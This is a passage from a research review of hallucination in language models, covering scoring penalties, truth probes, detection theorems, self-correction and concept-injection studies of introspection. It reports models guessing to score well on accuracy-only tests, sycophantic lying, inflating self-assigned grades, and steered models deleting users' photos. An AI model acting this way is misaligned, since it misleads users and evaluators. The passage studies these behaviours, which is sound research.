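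Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing right on a test that gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess scores 0.1 points on average, so the model should guess. If the test deducts L points for each wrong answer, a guess scores 0.1 − 0.9L on average, which is negative when L exceeds 1/9. In general, with a penalty of t/(1 − t), guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than t.

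| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess with a 10% chance | Guess with a 60% chance | Guess with a 95% chance | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | −2.60 | −0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 9 | −8.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect of this grading with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. One model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, but if each wrong answer lost a point, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini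 would score −51.

Human preferences can also encourage models to make up facts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If their choices determine the reward, a model can receive a higher reward for inventing a plausible answer than for admitting it doesn't know.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating the scoring rule in the question. They tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models abstained more when the penalty for a wrong answer was larger, but not enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores and would have scored higher by never answering.

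That result is clearer evidence of overconfidence than of its cause. The models were given the rule and still guessed too often, which fits the theory that earlier training had rewarded guessing. But the experiment didn't include retraining a model under a different rule to see whether it would hallucinate less. The arithmetic behind the argument about incentives is correct, but how much of today's hallucination those incentives explain is still unknown.

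### Asking the model, and reading its activations

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some internal sign that its answer may be wrong. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such a sign by having a model propose an answer, asking it whether that answer was true, and recording the probability it gave to "true". The larger models judged their own answers reasonably well. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer, but this skill carried over only partly to new kinds of questions.

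Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on the hidden states of models reading sentences that people had labelled true or false. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) lists this among the results that started the search for truth probes.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024), which Agolli cites, found that probes detect errors best when they read the activations at the exact answer, meaning the tokens that, if altered, would change whether the response is correct. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney, which lies on the coast", the exact answer is "Sydney". Earlier probes usually read the activations at the last token of the response.

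This method scored 0.85 on one dataset, against 0.74 for asking the model. But Agolli notes that the probes transferred poorly from one dataset to another, and that researchers could match most of the performance that did transfer by using the output probabilities alone. On new questions, the probes may therefore be detecting ordinary confidence in the chosen words rather than a separate record of truth.

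There is better evidence that models *use* their confidence. Kumaran and colleagues, whose work Agolli also describes, measured the probability that the model Gemma 3 12B gave to the words of its answer, then gave it contrary advice. The model changed its answer very readily when its confidence was below a certain threshold, but abruptly stopped doing so above it. The same group later found causal evidence that internal representations of confidence drive decisions to abstain. However, Wang and colleagues found that the confidence models express in words did not guide abstention, even when penalties made abstaining the best choice.

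### Features for known and unknown names

Before a model answers, its activations can sometimes indicate that it lacks the relevant facts. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Gemma models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Some features were active for the names of films, cities, songs and athletes that the model could recall facts about, and others were active for names that it could not.

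The researchers then strengthened an "unknown" feature in a chat version of the model, which made it refuse questions about people it had learned about. Strengthening a "known" feature made it invent details about people who didn't exist. The features therefore carry information about what the model can recall and also affect whether it answers.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. The mechanism fails when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't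 write, apparently because its familiarity with his name had suppressed the refusal.

This is a better candidate for an internal misrepresentation than the 365 equal probabilities. It seems to meet all three of Harding's criteria, because the feature carries information, the model uses it, and with Karpathy it led the model to proceed as though it had an answer. But the old dispute about content applies here too. If the feature means "this name is familiar", it was correct about Karpathy and the error was in how the later layers used it, whereas it was false if it means "the answer is available". Millikan would probably favour the second reading, because suppressing refusals helped in training when the model did have the answer. Neander would favour the first, because the feature responds to familiarity.

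Models differ widely in how often they state facts about invented names. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 made-up names of microbe species, with a prompt that allowed "NA" as an answer. The models assigned properties to the non-existent species in 33.6% of responses, ranging from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct. Both are small models, so size alone can't explain the gap. OpenAI suggests that a small model may even have an easier task. For example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can simply report that, whereas one with a little has to estimate how far its knowledge goes.

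### Does a truth probe track truth?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, objected that a probe may succeed by tracking something that only correlates with truth in its training sentences. They trained probes by Azaria and Mitchell's method on ordinary statements and tested them on negated ones. A probe that had learned truth should have classified "Paris is not the capital of France" as false, but on negated statements theirs often did little better than chance.

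They raised a similar doubt about contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It takes a statement and its negation and looks for a probe whose two outputs, p and q, behave like the probabilities of opposites. The loss is

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the outputs add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. A truth probe meets both conditions, but so does a probe for popular opinion. If the popular-opinion probe gives "Bats are blind" a score of 1 and "Bats are not blind" a score of 0, its loss is zero even though both scores are wrong. Farquhar and colleagues later confirmed that arbitrary features of a model's internal states can satisfy objectives based only on consistency. Bielecka's coherence account had the same problem on the sloping floor, where a false model of the robot's leg agreed with its readings.

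In 2024 Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation for the failure on negations. They reported that two directions in the activations matter. The first separates true statements from false ones. The second does the same for ordinary statements but reverses for negated ones. A probe trained only on ordinary statements can't distinguish the two directions, so it may rely on both. Suppose it weights the first by 0.4 and the second by 0.6, and a statement's value along each is +1 or −1. A true ordinary statement scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, but a true negated statement scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the probe labels it false. Training on both kinds of statement removes the ambiguity. On this view, low transfer can result from the choice of training data and doesn't show that a general truth direction is missing.

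*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested this more widely on Llama-3.3-70B. Within each domain, linear probes had AUCs above 0.95, and those for five types of truth transferred well to one another. But they failed on sycophantic lying, in which the model tells users what they want to hear, and on a type the paper calls expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on the latter had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five truth types, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. The probe had therefore found information about truth but with the sign reversed, so it tended to rank false statements as truer than true ones.

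A probe trained on all the domains performed well on each one, which supports the claim that a general direction exists. This result doesn't show how the probe would perform on a kind of falsehood missing from its training data. Probes also transferred better between sycophancy and the other types in base models than in chat models, so later training had apparently changed how the model encodes sycophancy. That gives a reason to expect new kinds of falsehood.

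Probes transfer even less well from one model to another. *CHORD* (2026) trained three kinds of hallucination detector on the activations of Llama, Qwen and Ministral models with about eight billion weights each. The detectors worked on the model they were trained on but performed close to chance on the others.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) avoids the problem by using a separate observer model to read the finished answer, with a probe on the observer's activations. When moved to a new question-answering benchmark, these probes scored between 0.837 and 0.943, although the threshold for raising an alarm had to be reset. Pooling different tasks inflated the results on the original benchmark, where one probe scored 0.894 on pooled answers but 0.859 when averaged task by task. Hallucination is more common in some tasks than in others, so recognising the task helps a probe score well on pooled answers,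 as recognising the hospital helped the X-ray networks.

If a second model can detect an unsupported answer by reading it, a successful probe doesn't prove that the first model registered the error. Interventions are better evidence. In work on "inference-time intervention", Li and colleagues shifted activations along directions found by truth probes and made a model's answers more truthful. This partly answers Levinstein and Herrmann's objection, because the direction affects behaviour in the expected way. But the result doesn't rule out that the direction represents a close substitute for truth, such as "what a careful source would say", which would have almost the same effects. Herrmann and Levinstein have since proposed that a belief-like state should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model. The probes from 2026 suggest that uniformity is the hardest of these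 criteria to meet.

### A theorem about detecting hallucination

All the supervised probes learn from statements that people have labelled false. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a detector could work without such labels.

The setting is a finite or infinite list of possible worlds, each defined as the set of statements true in it. One is the real world, but the detector isn't told which. It receives the real world's true statements one at a time, in any order, and each one eventually appears. It can check whether a statement belongs to any given world on the list and whether the language model would produce it. After each example, the detector guesses whether the model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct after some point, however late.

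Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when a learner could identify the real world from true statements alone. In the straightforward half of the proof, the learner identifies the real world, and the detector then goes through all possible statements, looking for one that the model produces but that is false in that world.

The other half of the argument uses a detector to identify the world. The learner rules out any candidate world that lacks a true statement once that statement appears among the examples. A candidate that contains all the true statements and some extra ones never conflicts with the examples, but the learner can give it to the detector as if it were the output of a language model. A working detector will eventually report hallucination, and the learner can then rule out that candidate too.

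In 1967 E. Mark Gold showed that such identification is impossible for some collections of worlds, and Dana Angluin later found the exact condition, which few collections meet. A street with numbered houses shows the problem. Either the street goes on forever or it ends at some house, and the model claims that every number exists. The following sequence defeats any detector:

1. Show it house 1, house 2, house 3 and so on until it says that the model is truthful. It must say so eventually, because the street may be endless.
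2. Show it the same houses again and again until it says that the model hallucinates. It must say so eventually, because the street may end there.
3. Go back to new houses and repeat.

Every house eventually appears, so the street is endless and the model is truthful, yet the detector never stops changing its mind.

(Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their definitions with worlds that each consist of the multiples of one number, and they state that no detector exists for these. That appears to be a slip. A detector can guess that the smallest number seen so far generates the world, and once that number has appeared, the guess is right for good.)

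Detection becomes possible for every such list if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, because it then only has to check whether the model would produce any of them. If the street ends at 40, the detector will eventually receive "house 41 exists" labelled as false and find that the model produces it. If the street is endless, the detector never receives such a label and correctly continues to report that the model is truthful.

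The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, not whether a particular answer is false. The positive half assumes error-free labels that eventually cover every statement, with no limit on how long this takes. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong.

The negative half also depends on what true text contains. If it included "there is no house 41", the detector could label "house 41 exists" as false by itself. Correct examples would therefore be enough if every statement or its negation eventually appeared. Real text states some negations of this kind, such as corrections of popular myths, but nobody writes out the 364 dates on which a person was not born. Prediction training leaves a model most likely to invent an answer about facts like birthdays,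 where the false alternatives are not written down.

### Correcting answers without outside feedback

Even a model that has a sign of its own errors may be unable to act on it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and revise their answers without outside information. The models changed right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. Some earlier studies reported improvement, but they used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising.

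A model that is fairly good at spotting its own errors can still lower its score by reviewing its answers. In a hypothetical example, a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. On review, it objects to half of its 20 wrong answers and a tenth of its 80 right ones. It replaces every answer it objects to, and half of its replacements for wrong answers are correct. It gains 5 right answers and loses 8, so its score falls to 77. If it had started with 60 right answers, the same review would have gained 10 and lost 6. A model whose first answers are more accurate therefore needs to distinguish right answers from wrong ones more reliably for review to improve its score.

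Models also abandon correct answers when a user challenges them, as Agolli notes. Training a model on its own judgments can go wrong in other ways. When a model's rewards depend on the grades it gives its own work, the grades rise without a matching gain in accuracy. Performance has also collapsed suddenly after prolonged training on the majority vote of a model's own answers.

The 2023 conclusion is now too broad because of reasoning models, which developers train to write intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek-R1 reliably counts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" by spelling the word out, while DeepSeek-V3 fails. Each letter R1 writes becomes part of its input, so later steps can use information that was not explicit in the original tokens. Much of this ability comes from rewards for correct final answers, which the model receives during training but not when it runs.

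The results for factual recall are less consistent. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined questions more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and suggested that they might use their reasoning to recognise what they didn't know. Yet o4-mini, a later reasoning model, answered almost every question on the same test and got 75% of them wrong. Extra reasoning can't recover a birthday that the weights never stored, and whether it leads a model to abstain seems to depend on what training rewarded.

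The 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues also tested self-correction. Each of the four models answered a question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the model kept the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. This reduced wrong answers in all four models but also discarded some right ones. In another version, the model could not abstain and had to choose the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy. So current models can improve their answers without outside feedback, at least when they compare independent attempts instead of criticising a single one.

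Comparing two attempts at the same question detects uncertainty because guesses vary. If a model gives each of 365 dates the same probability, two attempts will agree only once in 365 times. But if it gives one false date a probability of 0.9, both attempts will produce that date 81% of the time, so the comparison will usually miss an error that the model has firmly stored. Both attempts come from the same weights, so they are not the independent indicators that Bielecka and Miłkowski recommend.

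### Should a negative self-assessment overrule the answer?

Agolli argues against requiring a model to withdraw every conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, a rule Agolli calls the veto.

His main case is an agent that examines a software library and soundly infers that attackers could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this are usually defective, but doesn't find a particular mistake. The agent accepts the warning when assessing itself, yet keeps its conclusion. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that the belief isn't justified.

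Philosophers disagree about what the agent should believe. On one view, the misleading warning still removes the agent's justification for its conclusion. On a second, the agent should drop the judgment that its reasoning was bad. On a third, the agent can rationally hold both the conclusion and the doubt, because the source code supports the conclusion and the evaluator's record supports the doubt.

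The best defence of the veto doesn't depend on this dispute. An agent that can't tell good warnings from misleading ones has to treat them all the same way, and if most are correct, it does better by heeding them. Agolli accepts this for such an agent, but replies that some artificial agents might have an internal signal that helps to tell the warnings apart but that they can't use when assessing themselves.

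Of the 1,000 invented conclusions from the start of the report, 900 rest on bad reasoning and 100 on good reasoning. The signal is present for 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Keeping a good conclusion scores +1, keeping a bad one scores −1, and withdrawing either scores 0.

| Policy | Good conclusions kept | Bad conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
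| Keep everything | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep conclusions with the signal | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| Keep conclusions with the signal, subject to the veto | 38 | 1 | 37 |

The self-assessment is usually right, but the veto applies only to the 101 disputed conclusions, and 57 of those rest on good reasoning. The self-assessment's overall accuracy is little guide to its accuracy in these cases, because a conclusion is disputed only when the signal supports it.

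With these numbers, the agent gains by keeping the conclusions that carry the signal only if the signal is more than nine times as likely to accompany good reasoning as bad. Agolli's is nineteen times as likely. Suppose instead that the signal were present for 85% of the good conclusions and 15% of the bad ones, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.85, the score of Orgad and colleagues' probe. The agent would keep 85 good conclusions and 135 bad ones and score −50, so it should withdraw everything. A graded signal could do better if the agent kept only the conclusions with the strongest readings. Still, the published probe scores don't show that any current model would gain by resisting a reliable warning. Those probes also measure whether answers are correct, while Agolli's argument requires a signal of whether the reasoning was sound.

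His case against automatic rules is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how good the signal is. He describes a second agent, an auditor, which concludes from two ledger entries with the same identifier that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, so the agent is right to object in its self-assessment, but it keeps its conclusion. Both agents reach conclusions that conflict with their self-assessments, but the auditor should withdraw its conclusion, while the security agent needs a better-informed self-assessment.

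Always revising the self-assessment to match the conclusion would make the auditor's correct self-assessment wrong. Rewarding a model whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree is no better, since the model can get that reward by making either one worse.

Agolli proposes that a negative self-assessment should trigger scrutiny, and should force withdrawal only if there is evidence that this improves the agent's record on the disputed conclusions. Suppose each reported conclusion gains or loses a point in the same way, and each check deducts 0.2 points but always finds bad reasoning. Reporting the 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would earn 57 − 44 = 13 points. Checking them all first and withdrawing those with bad reasoning would earn 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. For the 39 conclusions that the self-assessment approves, checking would lower the score from 37 to 30.2. The self-assessment is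 therefore useful for deciding which conclusions to check, even where it is a poor guide to withdrawing them.

Researchers could test whether a real model has this divided structure. First, they would hold the warning fixed and alter the internal signal. If the model has this structure, this should change how likely it is to keep its conclusion, but not its self-assessment. Then they would hold the signal fixed and vary the evaluator's record. This should change the self-assessment, but it should not change the conclusion when the signal is strong.

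## Models asked to notice changes made to their internal states

Agolli suggested altering a signal inside a model to see whether its self-assessment changes. Several groups have run a simpler experiment, in which they alter a language model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. Because the researchers make the change, they know the right answer, which they seldom do when a model describes its own workings in ordinary conversation.

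A model could pass this test and still be unable to find its own errors. Suppose a researcher asks two models for the capital of Australia. One has learned the right answer, Canberra, and the other has learned "Sydney" from an inaccurate text. The researcher can also add the activation pattern for either city, replacing what the model would have recalled.

| | State represents Canberra | State represents Sydney |
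|---|---|---|
| Researcher changed nothing | Usual and accurate | Usual but false |
| Researcher added the city | Unusual but accurate | Unusual and false |

A model that detects unusual states should flag every state that was altered, whether true or false, while one that detects misrepresentation should flag every false state, including one that nobody altered. Nearly all the experiments so far test whether models detect unusual states.

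### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced the method, which he calls concept injection:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record the activations in one layer just before it answers.
2. Subtract the average activations for the same request with other words. The remainder is a concept vector for bread.
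3. In a new conversation, explain that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. Add a multiple of the concept vector to the same layer while the model reads the question and writes its answer.
5. Repeat the conversation without adding anything.

If the layer had only two activations, they might be (5, 1) for bread and (2, 1) on average for other words. The concept vector would then be (3, 0), and an injection at strength 2 would add (6, 0) to the layer's activations at each token.

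Another model graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, report an injected thought, name the right concept, and report the thought before using the word for it. Without the last condition, a model could write about bread and then infer the injection from its own text. One answer first denied any injection, then used the word "amphitheaters", and only then reported a thought about amphitheaters.

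Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, all older than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials when the change was made at the best strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine gave a false alarm in 100 runs without a change, although that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Some variants that Anthropic trained to avoid refusing requests gave many false alarms. So did base models, which have had only prediction training, and no base model performed better than chance.

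Models often failed to notice weak injections, and strong injections dominated their answers. At intermediate strengths, a model might deny the injection in an answer that plainly showed its effects. After an injection of "ocean", one model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. Other models may differ. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Godet in which injections pushed Mistral-22B towards "yes" about as much when it was asked whether 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was asked about the injection.

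### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

1. *Accuracy.* The description is true of the state.
2. *Grounding.* The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a neural network only because it learned to say so fails this criterion.
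3. *Internality.* The influence does not pass through the model's own output, as it did with the amphitheatres.
4. *Metacognitive representation.* The model registers a fact about its state before describing it, instead of translating the state directly into a word.

Lindsey asks the model whether there is an injected thought, and not just what it is thinking about, because of the fourth criterion. A bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model could say that it is thinking about bread without registering anything about itself. The vector has no such direct connection to the word "yes". Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

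A report is accurate here if it correctly describes the model's internal state, whether or not that state correctly represents the world. If a researcher injects "Sydney" and the model reports an injected thought about Sydney, the report is accurate regardless of which city is Australia's capital.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to error detection. He showed a model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. But if he added the vector for "bread" to the activations for the earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Adding the vector after the answer didn't have this effect.

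The model therefore seems to compare the word with a trace of what it was about to output. This resembles the coherence checks that Bielecka and Miłkowski describe, and it fails when someone falsifies the trace. The comparison tests whether an answer matches an earlier internal state, not whether either is true, so a model that had been about to output "Sydney" would accept "Sydney" as its own answer.

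### How a change in activations leads to a "yes"

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, a model whose weights Google has published. They injected 500 concepts and traced the effects through sets of learned features, each active for a particular kind of pattern.

Without an injection, features that the researchers call gates are active and promote the answer "no". Earlier in the network, very many features called evidence carriers respond to injections, each to its own range of directions. These features suppress the gates, letting the model answer "yes". When the researchers reset the main gates to their values from a run without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, although the injection was still present.

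A single direction that promotes "yes" cannot fully explain this mechanism. If an injected vector raised the score for "yes" by pointing along that direction, the opposite vector would lower it. But when the researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between them in both directions, the model detected both injections in 23.3% of pairs. The gates can explain this, because they become less active when an injection pushes strongly in either direction.

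Nobody trains models on concept injection, so the ability must come from training for something else. The base version of Gemma reported injections in about 40% of runs that had one and 42% of runs that didn't, which is no better than chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training, the ability appeared with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. When Macar and colleagues did this training themselves, the detection rate exceeded the false alarm rate by 14.4 percentage points. When they trained on the preferred answers alone, the false alarm rate exceeded the detection rate. The contrast between preferred and rejected answers therefore seems to matter, though the researchers didn't establish what use the mechanism has in ordinary conversation.

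In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a model a prompt containing ten labelled tokens. They injected a concept at one of them or at none, and the model had to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". This avoided free-form answers and the need for a model to grade them. The model's first output token determined its answer, so it could not pick up clues from its own text.

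| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" when nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. These averages cover six ways of labelling the tokens, and results differed widely between them. With the digits 0 to 9 in shuffled order, Llama answered "none" in only 13% of runs where its internal states had not been changed. Zou and colleagues used only the concepts that had given the best results in a preliminary test, so the figures overstate performance on an average concept.

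The researchers traced the answers to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A group of 32 "gate heads" affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position it named. To separate the two roles, the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%.

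When the researchers redirected the router heads' attention to a different token, the models most often named that token, even though nothing had happened there. A report about an internal state can therefore be a misrepresentation too, and the model has no way to check it in this task.

### Detecting a change without identifying it

Macar and colleagues found that detecting an injected concept and naming it depend on largely different parts of the network. Detection works best when the concept is injected in the middle layers. Naming becomes easier when the injection is closer to the final layers, where a "bread" pattern can lead almost directly to the model producing the word.

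In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel write in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that Lederman and Mahowald's models often defaulted to common words when asked to name the injected concept. Similarly, in Lindsey's experiment, one variant of Opus 4 sometimes claimed to detect a concept when he had injected nothing, and it most often named "apple" or "elephant".

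Lederman and Mahowald also tested a simpler explanation, which Macar and colleagues call probability matching. Injecting a bread pattern may lead a model to predict text about bread and assign a low probability to the actual text. The model could then report an anomaly on that basis. Lederman and Mahowald found that this could explain some but not all of the behaviour. Either way, the model has detected a mismatch between its state and the conversation, not a false claim about bread.

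The injected pattern can be meaningless. Fornasiere and colleagues altered activations with dropout, which sets some to zero at random, and Gaussian noise, which adds random amounts to them. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) report in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that the models learned during prediction training to identify where the disturbance was.

Rubin and colleagues tested OLMo 3 32B on a similar task. The model read nine numbered sentences and had to say which one the researchers had altered by adding a vector to the activations for its words. Every run contained an alteration, so a general tendency to say yes, which Hahami and colleagues had found in an earlier study, could not improve the model's score. Half the vectors represented concepts and half were random directions. The researchers also trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the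 activations just before the model answered.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

A probe scored 37.2% even on an untrained network with random weights, where guessing would give 11.1%. The information was therefore available long before the model could report it. This is plausible because later tokens draw on the activations for earlier ones in any network of this design, and the added vector was four times as long as a typical activation vector.

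The finished base model scored 89.6%, so even if it found every concept, it must have found at least 79% of the random alterations. Zou and colleagues' models, by contrast, did worse than chance with random directions. The experiments differed in how strong the alterations were and how many tokens they altered, and such details matter a great deal. For example, when Rubin and colleagues made the same alteration six layers later, the base model's score fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

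Macar and colleagues' base models could not detect whether an injection had occurred, but this model could usually locate it. A model may therefore learn to compare positions within a run before it learns to judge whether a whole run is normal. Both abilities concern unusual activations. None of the nine sentences became false when the researchers altered its activations.

### Could the model have answered from its input?

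Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that evidence of introspection must meet two conditions. The first is privileged access, where the model's report depends on its internal states in a way that the input alone cannot explain. The second is second-order computation, where the model forms a representation about one of its own states, such as "my answer was a guess".

They first re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. It sorts sentences into two groups by how far a model's activations for each sentence lie along a chosen direction. The model then sees some sentences with their group labels and has to label new ones. Success might seem to require access to the activations, because they determine the labels.

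But the sentences may also differ in an obvious way, such as their subject or length. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the vectors that represent the input tokens before any layer has processed them. These classifiers matched or beat the models for directions along which the activations varied most. In a related version, the direction came from a probe for unethical actions. When the researchers shuffled the probe's training labels so that the direction no longer matched an obvious property of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

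The classifiers show that the original task doesn't require privileged access. The results with shuffled labels are weaker evidence that models lack such access, because a model might be able to access some of its states but not an arbitrary combination of thousands of activations.

Singh and colleagues applied the same check to a study of conflicting beliefs by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. For example, a model might know that Paris is the capital of France and then read evidence that the capital is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the model's hidden states encoded each city, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Gemma 3 27B predicted the level correctly 48% of the time for the true answer and 42% for the false one. A classifier that received only the vectors for "France" and "Rome" scored 57% and 50%. The task doesn't test whether a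 model notices misrepresentation, because the labels record how strong each belief is, not which one is true.

#### Confusing injections with prompts

Concept injection meets the privileged-access requirement by design, since the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues object that "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same runs. To separate the two claims, they added a "gaslight" condition, which left the activations unchanged but began the prompt with insistent text about a concept, such as a claim that the model is obsessed with it.

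Gemma 3 27B gave these answers when it could choose only between an injection and no injection:

| What the researchers did | "No injection" | "Injection" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% |
| Altered the activations | 87% | 11% |
| Added insistent text | 52% | 49% |

(The rows don't all add up to 100% because of rounding and invalid answers.)

The model reported an injection over four times as often for the insistent text as for a real injection. But neither available answer correctly described the text, so this version of the test may have forced the error. Singh and colleagues therefore also offered "prompt manipulation" as an answer. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B then labeled real injections "injection" 40% of the time and "prompt manipulation" 38% of the time. None of the models that had passed the two-answer test could reliably tell real injections from prompt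 manipulation.

The models could have identified the manipulated prompts without introspection, by reading the insistent text in them. Their failure to do so may partly reflect poor reading or a poor grasp of the task. Their confusion over real injections is more informative because those prompts contained no such text. It suggests that the models respond to something unusual without detecting its source.

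#### Is anomaly detection a kind of introspection?

Zou and colleagues reply that a model that detects an anomaly in its own activations has introspective access if its report meets Lindsey's criteria. Their task keeps the text fixed and scores only the first token, which rules out clues from the input and from the model's own output. They also cite the separate gate and router heads as evidence that the answer isn't a direct translation of the injected vector.

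Singh and colleagues require more than an accurate report that depends on the model's internal state. In their example, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds a certain length would meet that standard without representing the state, just as a thermostat's metal strip can respond to temperature without representing it. They compare the missing ability to reflection in computer programming, where a program can obtain descriptions of its own values as well as use them. Passing their three-answer test would not show that a model has this ability.

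Part of the disagreement is over how much the word "introspection" should imply. Lindsey defines it by function, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that he doesn't claim the stronger kind. The mechanisms involve several processing steps between an injection and a report, so they are more complicated than a single threshold. But this doesn't show that any of those steps represents "my state is abnormal" rather than "answer yes here".

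Singh and colleagues suggest testing whether a state that supposedly represents abnormal processing responds to many kinds of abnormality, and whether the model uses it for other purposes, such as hedging an answer. They also suggest testing whether the state tracks the abnormality itself or only a cue that often accompanies it. If a feature responds to long vectors, for example, researchers could make an injection that leaves the length unchanged, and find natural cases where the vector is long without an injection.

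### Injected pain that models do not report

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a direction in the activations of several open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. Adding this direction to the activations made specially trained models choose destructive actions, such as deleting a user's photographs, far more often. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether models report this state.

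He added the direction while a model read a neutral task and wrote its answer. In a new turn, he asked whether anything had changed and offered five answers: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotion, or nothing. The earlier answer's text might have revealed the injection, so he repeated the question with the same text but no injection. Only an improvement over this text-only version would count as access to the internal state.

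Ferrara examined 108 combinations of model version, emotion, strength and wording for the two smaller models, which have seven and eight billion weights. In 106 of them, the injected state never led to a correct answer where the text alone had failed. A larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, named the pain in none of 2,880 injected runs. When Ferrara kept the injected direction active during the question and the report, at about the strength used in the original study, models named pain in at most 1.9% of runs.

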